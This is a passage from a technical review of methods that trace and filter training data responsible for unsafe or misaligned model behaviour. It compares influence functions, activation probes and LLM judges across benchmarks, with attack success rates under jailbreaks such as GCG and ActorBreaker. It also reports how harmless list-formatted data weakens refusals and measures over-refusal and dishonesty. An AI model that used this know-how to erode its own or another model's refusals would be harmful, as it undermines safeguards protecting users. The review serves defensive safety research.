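Two defensible scoring methods can rank the same pool differently, and the mathematics alone isn't enough to determine which ranking to trust for a particular model. Researchers therefore test scores by mixing examples known to cause some behaviour into harmless data, fine-tuning a model on the mixture, and checking whether the scores rank the planted examples above the rest. If a model fine-tuned only on the harmless data doesn't show the behaviour, the planted examples must be responsible for it, at least as a group.

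### Risky financial advice

Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations to check their scoring methods before trying them on harder problems. For each method, they removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest, so a perfect method would have removed all the risky advice and nothing else. They then retrained the model on the remaining half, asked it eight questions 100 times each, and had GPT-4o judge the answers.

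| Method of removal | Bad advice caught | Bad advice left in the training set | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 6,000 of 12,000 | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 2,981 of 6,000 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC influence | 70.8% | 1,751 of 6,000 | 12.15% |
| Activation shift | 67.6% | 1,942 of 6,000 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 1,417 of 6,000 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 97.3% | 163 of 6,000 | 0.00% |
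| True labels | 100% | 0 of 6,000 | 0.00% |

The activation score left 191 more pieces of bad advice in the training set than EK-FAC did, yet the model retrained on that set gave about half as many misaligned answers. With about 800 answers per model, the difference between two of these rates has a standard error of roughly 1.5 percentage points from sampling alone, so EK-FAC's 1.8-point advantage over random removal could be chance. The 6-point gap between EK-FAC and the activation score is about four times the standard error, but Rosser and Lee give only one figure per method, so it is unknown how much the gap would change with a second training run.

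The gap could arise because some bad examples affect the model more than others, if filtering with EK-FAC removed the weaker ones. The choice of harmless conversations to delete could also contribute, since some may do more than others to keep the model behaving normally. Filtering with EK-FAC removed 1,751 of these conversations, and filtering with the activation score removed 1,942. Retraining on the advice left after EK-FAC filtering and the conversations left after activation-score filtering, and then on the opposite combination, would separate the two explanations, but Rosser and Lee didn't try it.

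Removing examples at random left the proportion of bad advice almost unchanged, so the resulting fall of nearly 5 points probably comes from training on half as much data.

The LLM judge did best on both measures. Its prompt was the same as in the team's other experiments, except for the description of the behaviour. It was also the most expensive method to run, followed by EK-FAC. The probe removed most of the misalignment at a much lower cost.

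### A few unsafe examples among 10,000

The safety task in DATE-LM, a benchmark by Jiao and colleagues, is harder than one in which half the pool is bad data, because unsafe examples make up less than 1% of each pool. The task has three pools, which share the same 10,000 ordinary conversations. Each pool adds unsafe examples from a different public collection of unsafe requests and responses: 97 from ToxicChat, 66 from XSTest-response or 70 from JailbreakBench. Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned three models on each pool and scored the examples against a target set of 10 to 30 held-out unsafe examples.

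They report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which suits rare targets better than AUC does. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are unsafe. The AUPRC is the average of the precision at each unsafe example in the ranking, where that example and all those ranked above it count as flagged. A perfect ranking has an AUPRC of 1, and a random one would have about 0.01 here, the share of unsafe examples in the pool.

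Jiao and colleagues also made a second version of each pool with 66 to 121 added examples of safe behaviour, such as refusals of toxic requests. Developers often include such examples to make a model safer, so a filter should keep them. The table gives averages over the three pools.

| Method | AUPRC without refusals | AUPRC with refusals |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 |
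| Llama Guard 3 8B (classifier) | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 0.269 | 0.253 |
| Representation similarity, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Representation similarity, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| LESS, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| EK-FAC, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| Gradient dot product, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.550 | 0.302 |

Adding about a hundred refusals barely affected the classifiers, but it lowered the AUPRC of the similarity and gradient scores by a fifth to nearly a half. EK-FAC needed too much memory and computing time for the 8B model, so its results come only from the smaller models. Among the gradient scores, those using a cosine did better on average than those using a plain dot product, which fits the earlier point that a gradient's size can outweigh its direction. WildGuard's results may be slightly inflated,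 since its developers also created XSTest-response.

In the JailbreakBench pool without refusals, EK-FAC ranked the unsafe examples perfectly on both of the 1B models, with an AUPRC of 1.000. With 100 refusals in the pool, its AUPRC was 0.373 on one model and 0.369 on the other. A score that ranked all 70 unsafe examples and all 100 refusals at the top, in random order, would have an AUPRC of a little over 0.4. The similarity suggests that EK-FAC's scores separated harmful requests from other requests but didn't separate responses that complied from refusals. Jiao and colleagues also examined each method's 100 highest-ranked examples and found that a substantial share of those picked by the attribution methods were safe responses.

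Adding refusals to the pool did not lower every figure. On ToxicChat with the Pythia 1B model, the figure for gradient cosine similarity rose from 0.106 to 0.362. The model also trains on the refusals, which changes its gradients, so a score that does poorly on one pool won't necessarily do poorly on another.

The choice of target text mattered even more. A developer tracing bad behaviour naturally starts from the model's own bad answers. When Jiao and colleagues used Pythia's unsafe answers as targets instead of the responses supplied with the datasets, EK-FAC's AUPRC on JailbreakBench fell from 1.000 to 0.007, the score of a random ranking. On XSTest-response it fell from 0.497 to 0.006. They attribute the drop to noise in the gradients of model-written text. They report the comparison only for Pythia 1B and only without refusals, but the drop is so large that a good benchmark score with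 curated targets is weak evidence that a method can trace a model's own outputs.

Jiao and colleagues then retrained models after removing the 30 examples ranked highest by either LESS, which represented the gradient scores, or WildGuard from the pools without refusals. Removal by LESS led to a lower attack success rate in all nine combinations of model and dataset, even though WildGuard was clearly better at detecting the ToxicChat and XSTest examples. For Llama 3.2 1B on XSTest, WildGuard had an AUPRC of 0.930 and LESS 0.792. Attack success was 68% before any removal, 66% after removal by WildGuard and 54% after removal by LESS. It was 52% for a model trained with no unsafe examples.

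These rates are noisy, and the comparison has no random control. The XSTest rates are all multiples of 2 percentage points, which suggests that the test used ten prompts with five answers each. For Llama 3.1 8B on ToxicChat, removing 30 examples chosen by LESS lowered attack success to 22.7%, compared with 32.0% for the model that never saw any of the 97 unsafe examples. Removing a third of the bad data can hardly work better than removing all of it, so gaps of around ten points may be chance. Nine wins out of nine are harder to attribute to chance, although the nine comparisons share models and prompts.

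Methods also ranked differently on detection and effect in FTRACE, an older benchmark of simple facts. Jiao and colleagues used it to compare LESS with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. With Pythia 1B, BM25 found 78% of the supporting sentences in its top 50, and LESS found 17%. But after retraining without BM25's ten highest-ranked sentences, the model still gave 49% of the facts correctly, compared with 37% after retraining without LESS's. The model apparently did not depend most on the sentences that state a fact most plainly. In DATE-LM's own factual task, Jiao and colleagues had swapped some names for wrong ones so that shared words were less of a clue. There LESS beat BM25 on all three models, both at finding the responsible examples and at changing the model's answers after retraining.

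### Why target texts carry irrelevant signal

An unsafe answer consists mostly of ordinary language. The loss is an average over tokens, so the gradient of a target example with N tokens, of which k carry the harmful content, is

∇ℓ(z′) = (k/N) ḡ_critical + ((N − k)/N) ḡ_neutral

where ḡ_critical and ḡ_neutral are the average gradients of the two kinds of token. If 10 tokens in a 200-token answer are harmful, their average gets a weight of 5%. The other 95% rewards training examples that share the target's grammar, formatting or topic. Averaging over many targets removes some of this, but only the part that varies from one target to the next.

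*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2026) addresses this problem by separating critical tokens from neutral ones, such as stop words and harmless facts, and reducing how much the neutral ones contribute to the representations of both the targets and the training examples. This made existing attribution methods better at finding jailbreak data and gender bias, and the method outperformed the best competitors, most of which rely on moderation classifiers. An earlier version, DABUF, beat other methods by up to 7.5% in AUPRC on jailbreak data. When a model's outputs mixed safe and unsafe content, DABUF first used a moderation classifier to select a small set of unsafe training examples as targets.

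Removing neutral words may not help with refusals. If the critical tokens are in the request, they appear both in examples that comply with it and in examples that refuse it. To tell these apart, the method would have to give enough weight to the tokens that show whether the response complied, and those can be as ordinary as "Sure" or "Sorry".

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also blame noise for the failures of attribution by parameter gradients in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*. They compute gradients with respect to the model's activations instead, because they argue that activations encode meaning more directly than parameters do.

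Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, showed that the standard approach can fail badly on ordinary web text with no planted examples. They trained Pythia 160M, a small language model, on a billion tokens of web pages and computed each document's EK-FAC influence on a large set of toxic completions. Then they removed the highest-scoring documents and retrained from scratch. Removing up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33%, but perplexity on normal text worsened by 21% and accuracy on a word-prediction test fell by 13%.

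Many of the top documents were full of common tokens, such as punctuation and the word "the". Coalson and colleagues made two changes to the score. They subtract the influence on non-toxic text, much as the harmful-minus-safe gradient score does for refusals, and they score each token j separately:

s(j) = (ḡ_toxic − ḡ_safe)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(j)

A document's score is the sum of its token scores, so it can hide a toxic passage. Suppose three tokens in a 100-token document score 5 each and the other 97 score −0.2 each (invented numbers). The total is −4.4, so the document looks mildly beneficial, although it contains three of the worst tokens in the pool.

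Taking only the top-scoring tokens still didn't work in early experiments. The final method, IF-Guide, ranks documents by how many of their tokens score above the 99th percentile and by the sum of those scores. It then selects the high-scoring tokens from the top documents, along with their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of all tokens. IF-Guide keeps these tokens in the training data but reverses the sign of their loss, so training makes them less probable instead of more probable.

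The resulting models were up to ten times less toxic than models trained normally, and up to three times less toxic than models trained with standard alignment methods such as direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse responses. The penalty probably accounts for a good part of the reduction, since Coalson and colleagues found that removing toxic tokens was not enough. The reduction is therefore evidence for the whole procedure and only indirect evidence for the ranking. They also used the same toxicity classifier, Detoxify, to choose the toxic targets and to grade the finished models, so any toxicity it fails to recognise would be missed at both steps.

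*Concept Influence* dispenses with the target's wording almost entirely. A researcher first finds a direction v in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as "evil", for example by training a probe. The method then asks how a training example z affects the activation along that direction, v·a(x′), on a test input x′. With the sign set so that a high score means a stronger trait, the score is

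I(z) = −∇[v·a(x′)]ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

The score no longer depends on the probability of each word in a sample answer, but the target text still affects it, because the gradient depends on how the parameters shape the activations for that text.

Cheaper scores follow by dropping terms. Ignoring the curvature, and the way the two texts share parameters, leaves −v·∇ₐℓ(z), where the gradient is now taken over activations. This is roughly proportional to

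v·[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where y is the training response and y′ is the response that the model would have written itself. If the training response is more "evil" than the model's own, the example pushes the model towards the trait. Dropping the second term as well leaves v·a(x, y), a plain probe score. This saves the work of generating a response for every prompt, but it also flags examples that closely resemble what the model would have written anyway, from which it has little to learn.

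The tests used Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on four mixtures that were each half harmless and half flawed. The flawed halves contained misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mathematical mistakes. After the top-ranked examples were removed and the models retrained, an LLM judge scored the models from 0 to 100 for a trait. For Qwen and the "evil" trait, the full concept score did best on all four mixtures, and the faster versions matched ordinary influence functions in many cases. Results for Llama and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, were largely similar. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the plain probe score, 142 seconds with the difference score, and nearly 20 minutes with either form of influence function.

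Influence functions therefore seem to lose much of their performance in these tests because of the target text rather than the estimate of a training example's effect. The improvement requires the researcher to know the trait in advance and find a direction that represents it. An "evil" direction, for example, would be of little use for finding data that makes a model helpfully explain how to build a bomb.

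### Influential examples that lack the target property

All of these tests assume that the labelled examples are the responsible ones. Sindlinger and colleagues checked that assumption in small language models trained from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They chose four grammatical phenomena and a set of facts, removed the sentences containing each one, and trained a second model without them. They then kept only the test items that the model trained on all the data got right and the second model got wrong. For words such as "anymore", which need a negative context, removing the sentences lowered accuracy from 86% to 54%, close to chance, so those sentences clearly mattered.

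Next they ranked the training sentences by the difference between their influence on the correct version of each test item and on an incorrect one, and looked at the top ten. For test items like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained the phenomenon being tested. The share was at most 30% for reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", and at most 35% for facts. The sentences came from a sample of about five million, so these shares are probably far above chance. K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, did best on all four grammatical phenomena, and gradient similarity without a curvature correction did worst throughout.

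Most of the grammatical sentences that lacked the phenomenon were still related to it. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" could plausibly help a model expect "himself" after "the boy hurt". The results for facts were less encouraging. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences for a fact like "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. About a fifth were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23". Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to their use of normalised gradients, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight.

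The sentence "the boy hurt his knee" may be a genuine cause, even though a detection test would count it as an error. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested this by retraining, using 15 grammatical phenomena and five small models trained on Wikipedia. For each phenomenon, they ranked about 2.4 million sentences by influence, set aside every sentence that contained the phenomenon, removed the 60,000 highest-ranked of the rest, and trained again.

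For every phenomenon and in every model, accuracy fell more than it did after removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences chosen by BM25 lowered accuracy less, so shared vocabulary doesn't explain the effect. Removing a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 for removing another phenomenon's, so these sentences weren't just useful in general.

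Under the usual scoring rules, nearly all of these rankings would score poorly. Sentences that contained the phenomenon made up a median of 5.7% of the 60,000 most influential, and never more than about a third. Only five phenomena had enough direct examples for a comparison of equal size. For those five, removing 60,000 random direct examples did less harm than removing the indirect ones. This comparison somewhat favours the indirect examples, because only they were selected for their influence.

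The influential sentences often shared part of the phenomenon's structure. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" was among the most influential sentences for a rule about which noun a reflexive refers to when a relative clause comes between them. It has a reflexive but no relative clause. Dai and colleagues used hand-written rules to set aside the direct examples. The rules may have missed some, but they expect few because the rules were deliberately broad. The models are tiny by current standards, at 67 million parameters, and the test sentences come from templates. The study still provides unusually thorough evidence that an influential example need not look like the behaviour it supports, because it covers 15 phenomena and five starting points.

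The same problem affects safety data. Fine-tuning on some harmless lists weakens refusals, but a test that relies on planted examples labels those lists benign and penalizes a score for flagging them.

### Why planted data is an easy case

Planted examples tend to be plentiful, similar to one another and easy to recognise. In the financial mixture, they made up half the pool and came from a single dataset, while the harmless half came from another. A filter that detected only talk of money would probably have caught most of the planted examples. Each method also removed exactly as many examples as Rosser and Lee had planted, but a developer with an unexamined pool would not know how many to remove. Jiao and colleagues made unsafe examples rare, but they suggest that the gradient scores did so well on JailbreakBench because its text is highly structured.

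The design also favours behaviours that filtering can fix. Rosser and Lee chose the financial mixture partly because they knew removing the bad half would remove the misalignment. Sindlinger and colleagues required a property that a filter can isolate and that depends on particular examples, and the facts barely met that requirement. Removing the sentences that linked the two names in each fact, along with many that mentioned only one, lowered accuracy by less than 4 points. Only 52 facts from their main corpus and 261 from Wikipedia passed the check that the model had learned them from the removed text. A behaviour that a model learns in small amounts from across the whole pool has no set of responsible examples to find, so this kind of test can't include it.

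Goodfire made the same complaint about benchmarks built on deliberately poisoned data, so it studied the OLMo 2 case, where the harmful behaviour had arisen on its own. Rosser and Lee applied the methods that had passed their financial test to ordinary fine-tuning data. For most behaviours, the methods did no better than removing examples at random.

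## Removing high-risk examples and retraining

Ordinary fine-tuning data has no planted examples to check a ranking against, so the best test is to change the training set, retrain, and see whether the model behaves differently. Training only on the highest-risk examples shows how much harm they can do, but it is more useful, and harder, to show how much harm a developer can avoid by removing them from the full set.

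### A hundred harmless examples

In 2024, He and colleagues asked whether a small part of a harmless dataset causes most of the weakening of a model's refusals. They started from Llama 2 7B Chat, which gave real help with none of 520 harmful requests. They ranked the examples in Alpaca and Dolly by their two-sided gradient score, which is similarity to harmful answers minus similarity to safe ones. The target set was only ten requests about illegal activities. They then fine-tuned the model on the 100 highest-ranked examples for five passes, and ran the whole procedure five times.

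On Alpaca, attack success averaged 66.5% after training on the top 100 examples and 13.0% after training on 100 random ones. On Dolly, the averages were 53.3% and 8.2%. The top 100 Alpaca examples were harmless, but training on them led to about the same attack success as training on 100 openly harmful examples (65.8%). Ranking examples by how similar their activations were to those of harmful answers led to slightly higher attack success on Alpaca (71.0%) but much lower attack success on Dolly (31.8%). This method also ranked a set of maths problems in the wrong order.

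The comparison with safe answers turned out to be essential:

| Gradient ranking | Alpaca, top 100 | Alpaca, bottom 100 | Dolly, top 100 | Dolly, bottom 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers only | 46.6% | 53.1% | 4.9% | 47.9% |
| Harmful minus safe answers | 66.5% | 3.8% | 53.3% | 17.5% |

When the score used only harmful answers, the examples it ranked safest did more damage than the ones it ranked most dangerous. A developer who removed the examples ranked most dangerous from Dolly would have deleted some of its safest data.

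Of the 100 top-ranked Alpaca examples, 45 had prompts that asked for a list. To test whether the list format itself weakened safety, He and colleagues took 100 random examples and rewrote the responses as numbered or bulleted lists. Attack success rose from 13.0% to 55.5%, although the content was essentially the same. They suggest that such data changes how a model starts its response, so that "1. The first step is" replaces "I'm sorry, but".

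These experiments trained the model on the 100 examples alone, five times each, and never tested removing them from a larger set. Deleting the same 100 from the full Alpaca set of about 52,000 examples would leave thousands of similar lists and sums. One pass over the full set led to an attack success rate of 34.6%, and the experiments don't show how much a filter could reduce it.

### SafeTulu

Reddy and colleagues tested removal on a realistic scale in October 2026, when they filtered Tulu 3 to make a dataset called SafeTulu.

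The first problem was storage. Even a small language model has hundreds of millions of parameters, so nobody could keep a full gradient for each of 939,343 examples. In a linear layer of the network, however, the gradient of the weights is a sum over tokens of products of two vectors: the layer's input xₜ and the gradient at its output δₜ. Written as row vectors, each can be shortened to 32 numbers by multiplying it by a fixed random matrix P:

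M = Σₜ (δₜ P_out)ᵀ (xₜ P_in)

Random projections of this kind preserve dot products on average, so M can stand in for the full gradient when comparing examples. M still has 1,024 entries. The method approximates it as the product of two vectors, u and v, which leaves 64 numbers per layer. The similarity between a training example z and a target example z′ is then

s(z, z′) = Σ (u(z)·u(z′)) (v(z)·v(z′)), summed over layers

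This equals the dot product of the two compressed gradients. Reddy and colleagues also restricted the calculation to the last four blocks of layers to avoid working backwards through the whole network. They chose four based on a test on maths problems, where the scores had an AUC of 0.684 for predicting which questions a model would newly learn to answer. Using only two blocks lowered the AUC to 0.65, and using six or eight added little.

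The target set was 43,469 prompts with unsafe responses from SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. Reddy and colleagues grouped the targets into clusters with similar gradients and scored each training example against the nearest cluster. An example that closely matches one kind of unsafe response can therefore rank high even if it doesn't resemble the average target. They computed all the gradients with Qwen 3 0.6B, which took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. Then they deleted the highest-scoring 20%, about 188,000 examples, and trained four larger models on the rest.

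They compared the results with those from training on the full set and on three other versions of Tulu 3 that were also 20% smaller. For the first, they removed a random fifth of the texts. For the second, they removed the fifth that a Qwen 3 8B judge rated most unsafe on a scale from 0 to 5. For the third, they chose which fifth to remove with the two-sided gradient score, using SafeRLHF's unsafe and safe answers as targets. They measured attack success with GCG, an automated attack that adds a string of characters to a harmful request and adjusts the string until the model is more likely to comply. The table gives the mean and standard error over three training runs.

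| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Tulu 3 | 47.7 ± 0.7% | 38.0 ± 1.5% | 48.3 ± 0.3% | 11.7 ± 0.3% |
| Random removal | 52.0 ± 2.1% | 40.0 ± 0.6% | 48.0 ± 1.0% | 9.7 ± 0.7% |
| LLM judge | 47.3 ± 1.2% | 39.0 ± 1.6% | 46.3 ± 2.3% | 8.7 ± 0.7% |
| Two-sided gradient score | 46.3 ± 2.6% | 35.3 ± 2.0% | 49.0 ± 1.2% | 9.3 ± 0.7% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0 ± 1.5% | 30.3 ± 0.3% | 41.3 ± 2.4% | 7.0 ± 0.6% |

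Reddy and colleagues report a reduction of "up to 22%". This is the relative reduction on Qwen, where the rate fell by 10.7 percentage points, from 47.7% to 37.0%. The "up to 22%" figure covers only the three small models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the relative reduction was larger, at 40%, but the rate fell by only 4.7 points because it was already low.

Compared with random removal, SafeTulu lowered attack success by 15.0, 9.7, 6.7 and 2.7 points, in the order of the table. Each difference is at least 2.5 times its standard error. The standard errors are rough because they come from only three runs, but the result held in four models from three families, and none of these models was used to compute the scores. This is the best evidence so far that a gradient ranking can find harmful examples in a large, ordinary fine-tuning set.

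The advantage was smaller under ActorBreaker, an attack that starts with innocent questions and works towards the harmful request over several turns. SafeTulu again had the lowest rate on every model, but only by 2.7 to 6.0 points compared with random removal, about two standard errors in each case. About 40% of the attacks still succeeded against most of these models.

On a test of over-refusal, the SafeTulu models refused about as often as models trained on the full set, but more often than the random-removal models in three of four cases. This was clearest for Llama 3.2 1B, at 67.1% against 61.6%, so some of that model's apparent gain in safety may be general caution. Average scores for knowledge, instruction following, coding, mathematics and medicine never fell by more than one point compared with the full set, and many rose.

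The LLM judge was a weak baseline in this experiment. Its rubric targeted openly unsafe content, and Tulu 3 has little of that, so removing 20% of the data meant deleting many texts the judge had rated harmless, with ties broken at random. The judge removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of the maths, code, science and table datasets, which is what random selection among equal grades would produce. It did better when Reddy and colleagues removed a smaller share.

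SafeTulu's advantage over the two-sided score is harder to explain, because SafeTulu leaves out the comparison with safe answers that He and colleagues had found essential. The clusters may be part of the reason. He and colleagues took all ten of their targets from one category of harm and suspected that averaging over a diverse set would add noise. Reddy and colleagues' version of the two-sided score averages over all of SafeRLHF's categories. Testing the clustered score with and without safe answers would help to settle this.

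### Scores based on activations

Two other groups tried to find the harmful examples without computing gradients. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first examined how harmless fine-tuning changes a model's activations. After fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B's activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but the activations on harmful requests had shifted in the direction associated with complying. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the model still recognises harm but has become more compliant in general.

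Zhang and colleagues took 100 harmful requests, each with a compliant answer and a refusal, and subtracted the average activation of the refusals from the average activation of the compliant answers. Their score measures how far a training example would push the model in the resulting direction. It has the same form as the difference score in *Concept Influence*, which compares the training response with the one the model would have written. To avoid generating a response for every prompt, Zhang and colleagues used the activation at the prompt's last token in place of the model's own response.

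LARF, the method that Li, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, is an activation version of the two-sided gradient score:

score(z) = cos(r(z), r_unsafe) − cos(r(z), r_safe)

Here r(z) is the activation at the end of the example, and the other two vectors are averages over harmful answers and refusals. The activations come from the layer that affects refusals most, which was layer 13 in Llama 3 8B. The team found this layer by strengthening and weakening each layer's weights by 10% or 20% and counting how many harmless but sensitive-looking requests the model refused.

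Both groups first repeated the 2024 experiment with newer models and 1,000 examples instead of 100. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on parts of Alpaca and tested it on DirectHarm4, a set of plainly worded harmful requests. Attack success was 12.75% before fine-tuning. It rose to 63.75% with their top 1,000 examples and 36.75% with a random 1,000, but fell to 1.50% with the bottom 1,000. Refusals left in the pool could explain the drop, because a score based on distance from refusal would rank them lowest and training on them would make a model safer. He and colleagues had deleted refusals before scoring.

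The removal test in *DataShield* used 10,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, of which each method removed the 2,000 it ranked as most dangerous. These are the attack success rates on DirectHarm4:

| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | Nothing removed | Two-sided gradient score | LARF | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 17.75% | 15.00% | 14.25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.00% | 61.75% | 52.00% | 39.50% | 32.50% |
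| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.00% | 80.50% | 71.50% | 50.25% | 47.00% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Alpaca | 9.50% | 61.75% | 60.25% | 34.75% | 26.75% |

The table omits Dolly results for Llama 3 and Qwen because some are probably copying errors. Two sets of three attack rates appear under both models with identical decimals, and one set is labelled as a different method under each.

Zhang and colleagues didn't remove 2,000 examples at random for comparison, and the effect of doing so is hard to guess. Qwen's attack success rate was lower after training on 1,000 random Alpaca examples (26.25%) than on 10,000 (61.75%), but Llama 3's was higher (36.75% after 1,000 and 23.75% after 10,000). Removing the same number of examples using the two-sided gradient score is a rough substitute for the missing control. On Qwen, this made almost no difference, while DataShield cut the rate by more than half. A 33-point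 gap is unlikely to be noise, so the ranking probably matters a good deal, but the size of its advantage over random removal is unknown.

Li and colleagues did include a random control, averaged over three runs, in their removal test, and they found much smaller effects. They removed 2,000 of the 10,000 examples in each of three specialised datasets. Each cell below shows the attack success rate on DirectHarm4 after random removal, followed by the rate after removal by LARF.

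| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 28.00% → 22.00% | 14.50% → 10.25% | 37.50% → 31.50% |
| Medical questions | 29.25% → 28.75% | 11.00% → 10.25% | 25.75% → 20.50% |
| Mathematics | 18.75% → 18.00% | 14.50% → 14.50% | 26.25% → 25.50% |

The median improvement is 0.75 points, or three of DirectHarm4's 400 requests. LARF lowered attack success in eight of the nine cases and tied in the other, although Li and colleagues write that it lowered attack success in every case. The improvements on code are large enough to be useful, but those on mathematics could easily be due to chance. Removing examples by rank can also do worse than removing them at random. When the two-sided gradient score was used to choose which medical examples to remove, Llama 3.1's attack success was 20.50%, nearly twice the 11.00% after random removal.

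In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, LARF did far better on Alpaca, lowering Llama 3.1's rate from 61.75% to 39.50%. Part of the difference is because their experiment had no random control and used a different judge of harmfulness. The data probably matters too. Alpaca mixes lists, sums, stories and short facts, so some examples can be much more damaging than others. In a set of 10,000 maths problems with worked solutions, the 2,000 highest-scoring examples are much like the other 8,000, so removing them changes little.

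### PRISM

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, returned to influence functions but changed how they combine the target examples. Each target is a question q with an unwanted answer and a better one. An ordinary influence score gives every question the same weight. PRISM weights each question by how much the model already leans towards the unwanted answer:

π(q) = p(unwanted) / [p(unwanted) + p(better)]

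where p is the model's average probability per token (the geometric mean, so long answers aren't penalised). A training example z then gets the score

∇ℓ(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ · (1/|Q|) Σ π(q) [g_unwanted(q) − g_better(q)]

where Q is the set of target questions and each g is the gradient of the loss on an answer. Lin and colleagues prove that, for very small changes in the training weights, this ranking raises their measure of preference for the target answers at least as much as equal weighting does. The proof assumes that H is positive definite, which the Hessian of a fine-tuned language model usually is not.

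One test of PRISM used fine-tuning sets in which 1%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the examples were wrong maths, wrong medical answers or insecure code. Three models were retrained after filtering, and their rate of dishonesty was measured on MASK, an honesty benchmark. Across 20 combinations, the dishonesty rate averaged 53.1% after removal by PRISM and 56.9% after random removal. PRISM did better than random removal in 19 combinations and tied in the other. Removal by an LLM judge averaged 57.0%, no better than random removal.

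Each figure comes from a single training run. The rates are consistent with a test of 274 questions, which gives a standard error of about 3 points per rate, so most of the individual wins could be noise, though 19 wins out of 20 are much harder to attribute to luck. But Lin and colleagues took their target questions from MASK too. They collected questions on which fine-tuning had made the model's answers worse, and used the answers from before and after fine-tuning as target pairs. The other gradient and activation methods used the same information, so the comparison with them is fair. Random removal and the LLM judge did not, so part of PRISM's advantage over those two may be specific to MASK.

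The unfiltered mixtures also caused less misbehaviour than one would expect from the experiment's design. Llama 3.1 8B was dishonest 53.3% of the time before fine-tuning, but only 48.5% after training on the mixture with 1% wrong maths. In nine of the 20 cases, the model was less dishonest after training on the unfiltered mixture than before fine-tuning. A lower rate after filtering is still an improvement in those cases, but it can't come from repairing damage done by the bad examples.

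### Behaviours that filtering did not remove

The most discouraging results come from Rosser and Lee, who used ordinary data to compare removing examples by four kinds of score with removing them at random. They started from OLMo 3 7B, an open model, at the checkpoint just before its developers trained it to be an assistant. To keep costs down, they trained a small set of added weights on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the original fine-tuning data.

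They chose seven behaviours that had become more common after fine-tuning. The model more often used bold text, presented both sides of a question, cited ethical frameworks, leaned liberal, sided with the Chinese government, told users that their feelings were valid, and refused harmful requests while suggesting alternatives. For each behaviour, they ranked all the examples with an LLM judge, a probe, an activation score and EK-FAC. They removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the retrained model's answers to 100 questions.

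For most behaviours, none of the methods beat random removal at either size, with refusal the clear exception. Removing the examples the probe ranked highest also seemed to reduce the use of ethical frameworks, but the resulting model had hardly learned to be an assistant and scored like the untrained checkpoint on every other behaviour.

The result for feelings is especially surprising because only about 50 of the documents (0.2%) contain "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Any reasonable ranking should put most of those 50 in its top 2,500, yet removing the top 2,500 didn't reduce how often the model told users that their feelings were valid.

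Two further experiments made it less likely that the scores had missed the right documents. In one, Rosser and Lee trained the model only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems. Nearly all the behaviours still appeared, including the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides, although bold text and validation of feelings were less common than after training on the full sample. Refusal did not increase. In the other experiment, they kept every document but deleted the double asterisks that mark bold text. The share of the model's answers that used bold did not fall.

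They offer two explanations. The first is that fine-tuning teaches these behaviours through small effects spread over all the data, so no particular documents are responsible. The second is that the model already had the behaviours before fine-tuning, as parts of an assistant character, and almost any assistant-style data brings out the whole character. The second explanation is plausible because OLMo 3's earlier training included 100 billion tokens rich in instructions and reasoning, among them Tulu 3.

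Rosser and Lee favour the second explanation and tested it in several ways. When they made the earlier checkpoint start its reasoning with "Okay, ", it moved closer to the fine-tuned model on most behaviours and matched it on some, but it refused no more often than before. They also cut off the fine-tuned model's answers just before a behaviour appeared and let the earlier checkpoint continue. It carried on in the same way for all behaviours except validation of feelings and refusal, so fine-tuning seems to have taught those two.

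This leaves validation of feelings unexplained. The model apparently learned it during fine-tuning, and few documents contain it, yet filtering didn't remove it. Filtering worked somewhat better when retraining started from a still earlier checkpoint, from before the 100 billion tokens, especially for validation of feelings at 10%. But the models that showed less of a behaviour were often worse assistants in general, so part of the apparent success may come from poorer training.

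### What could explain the different results

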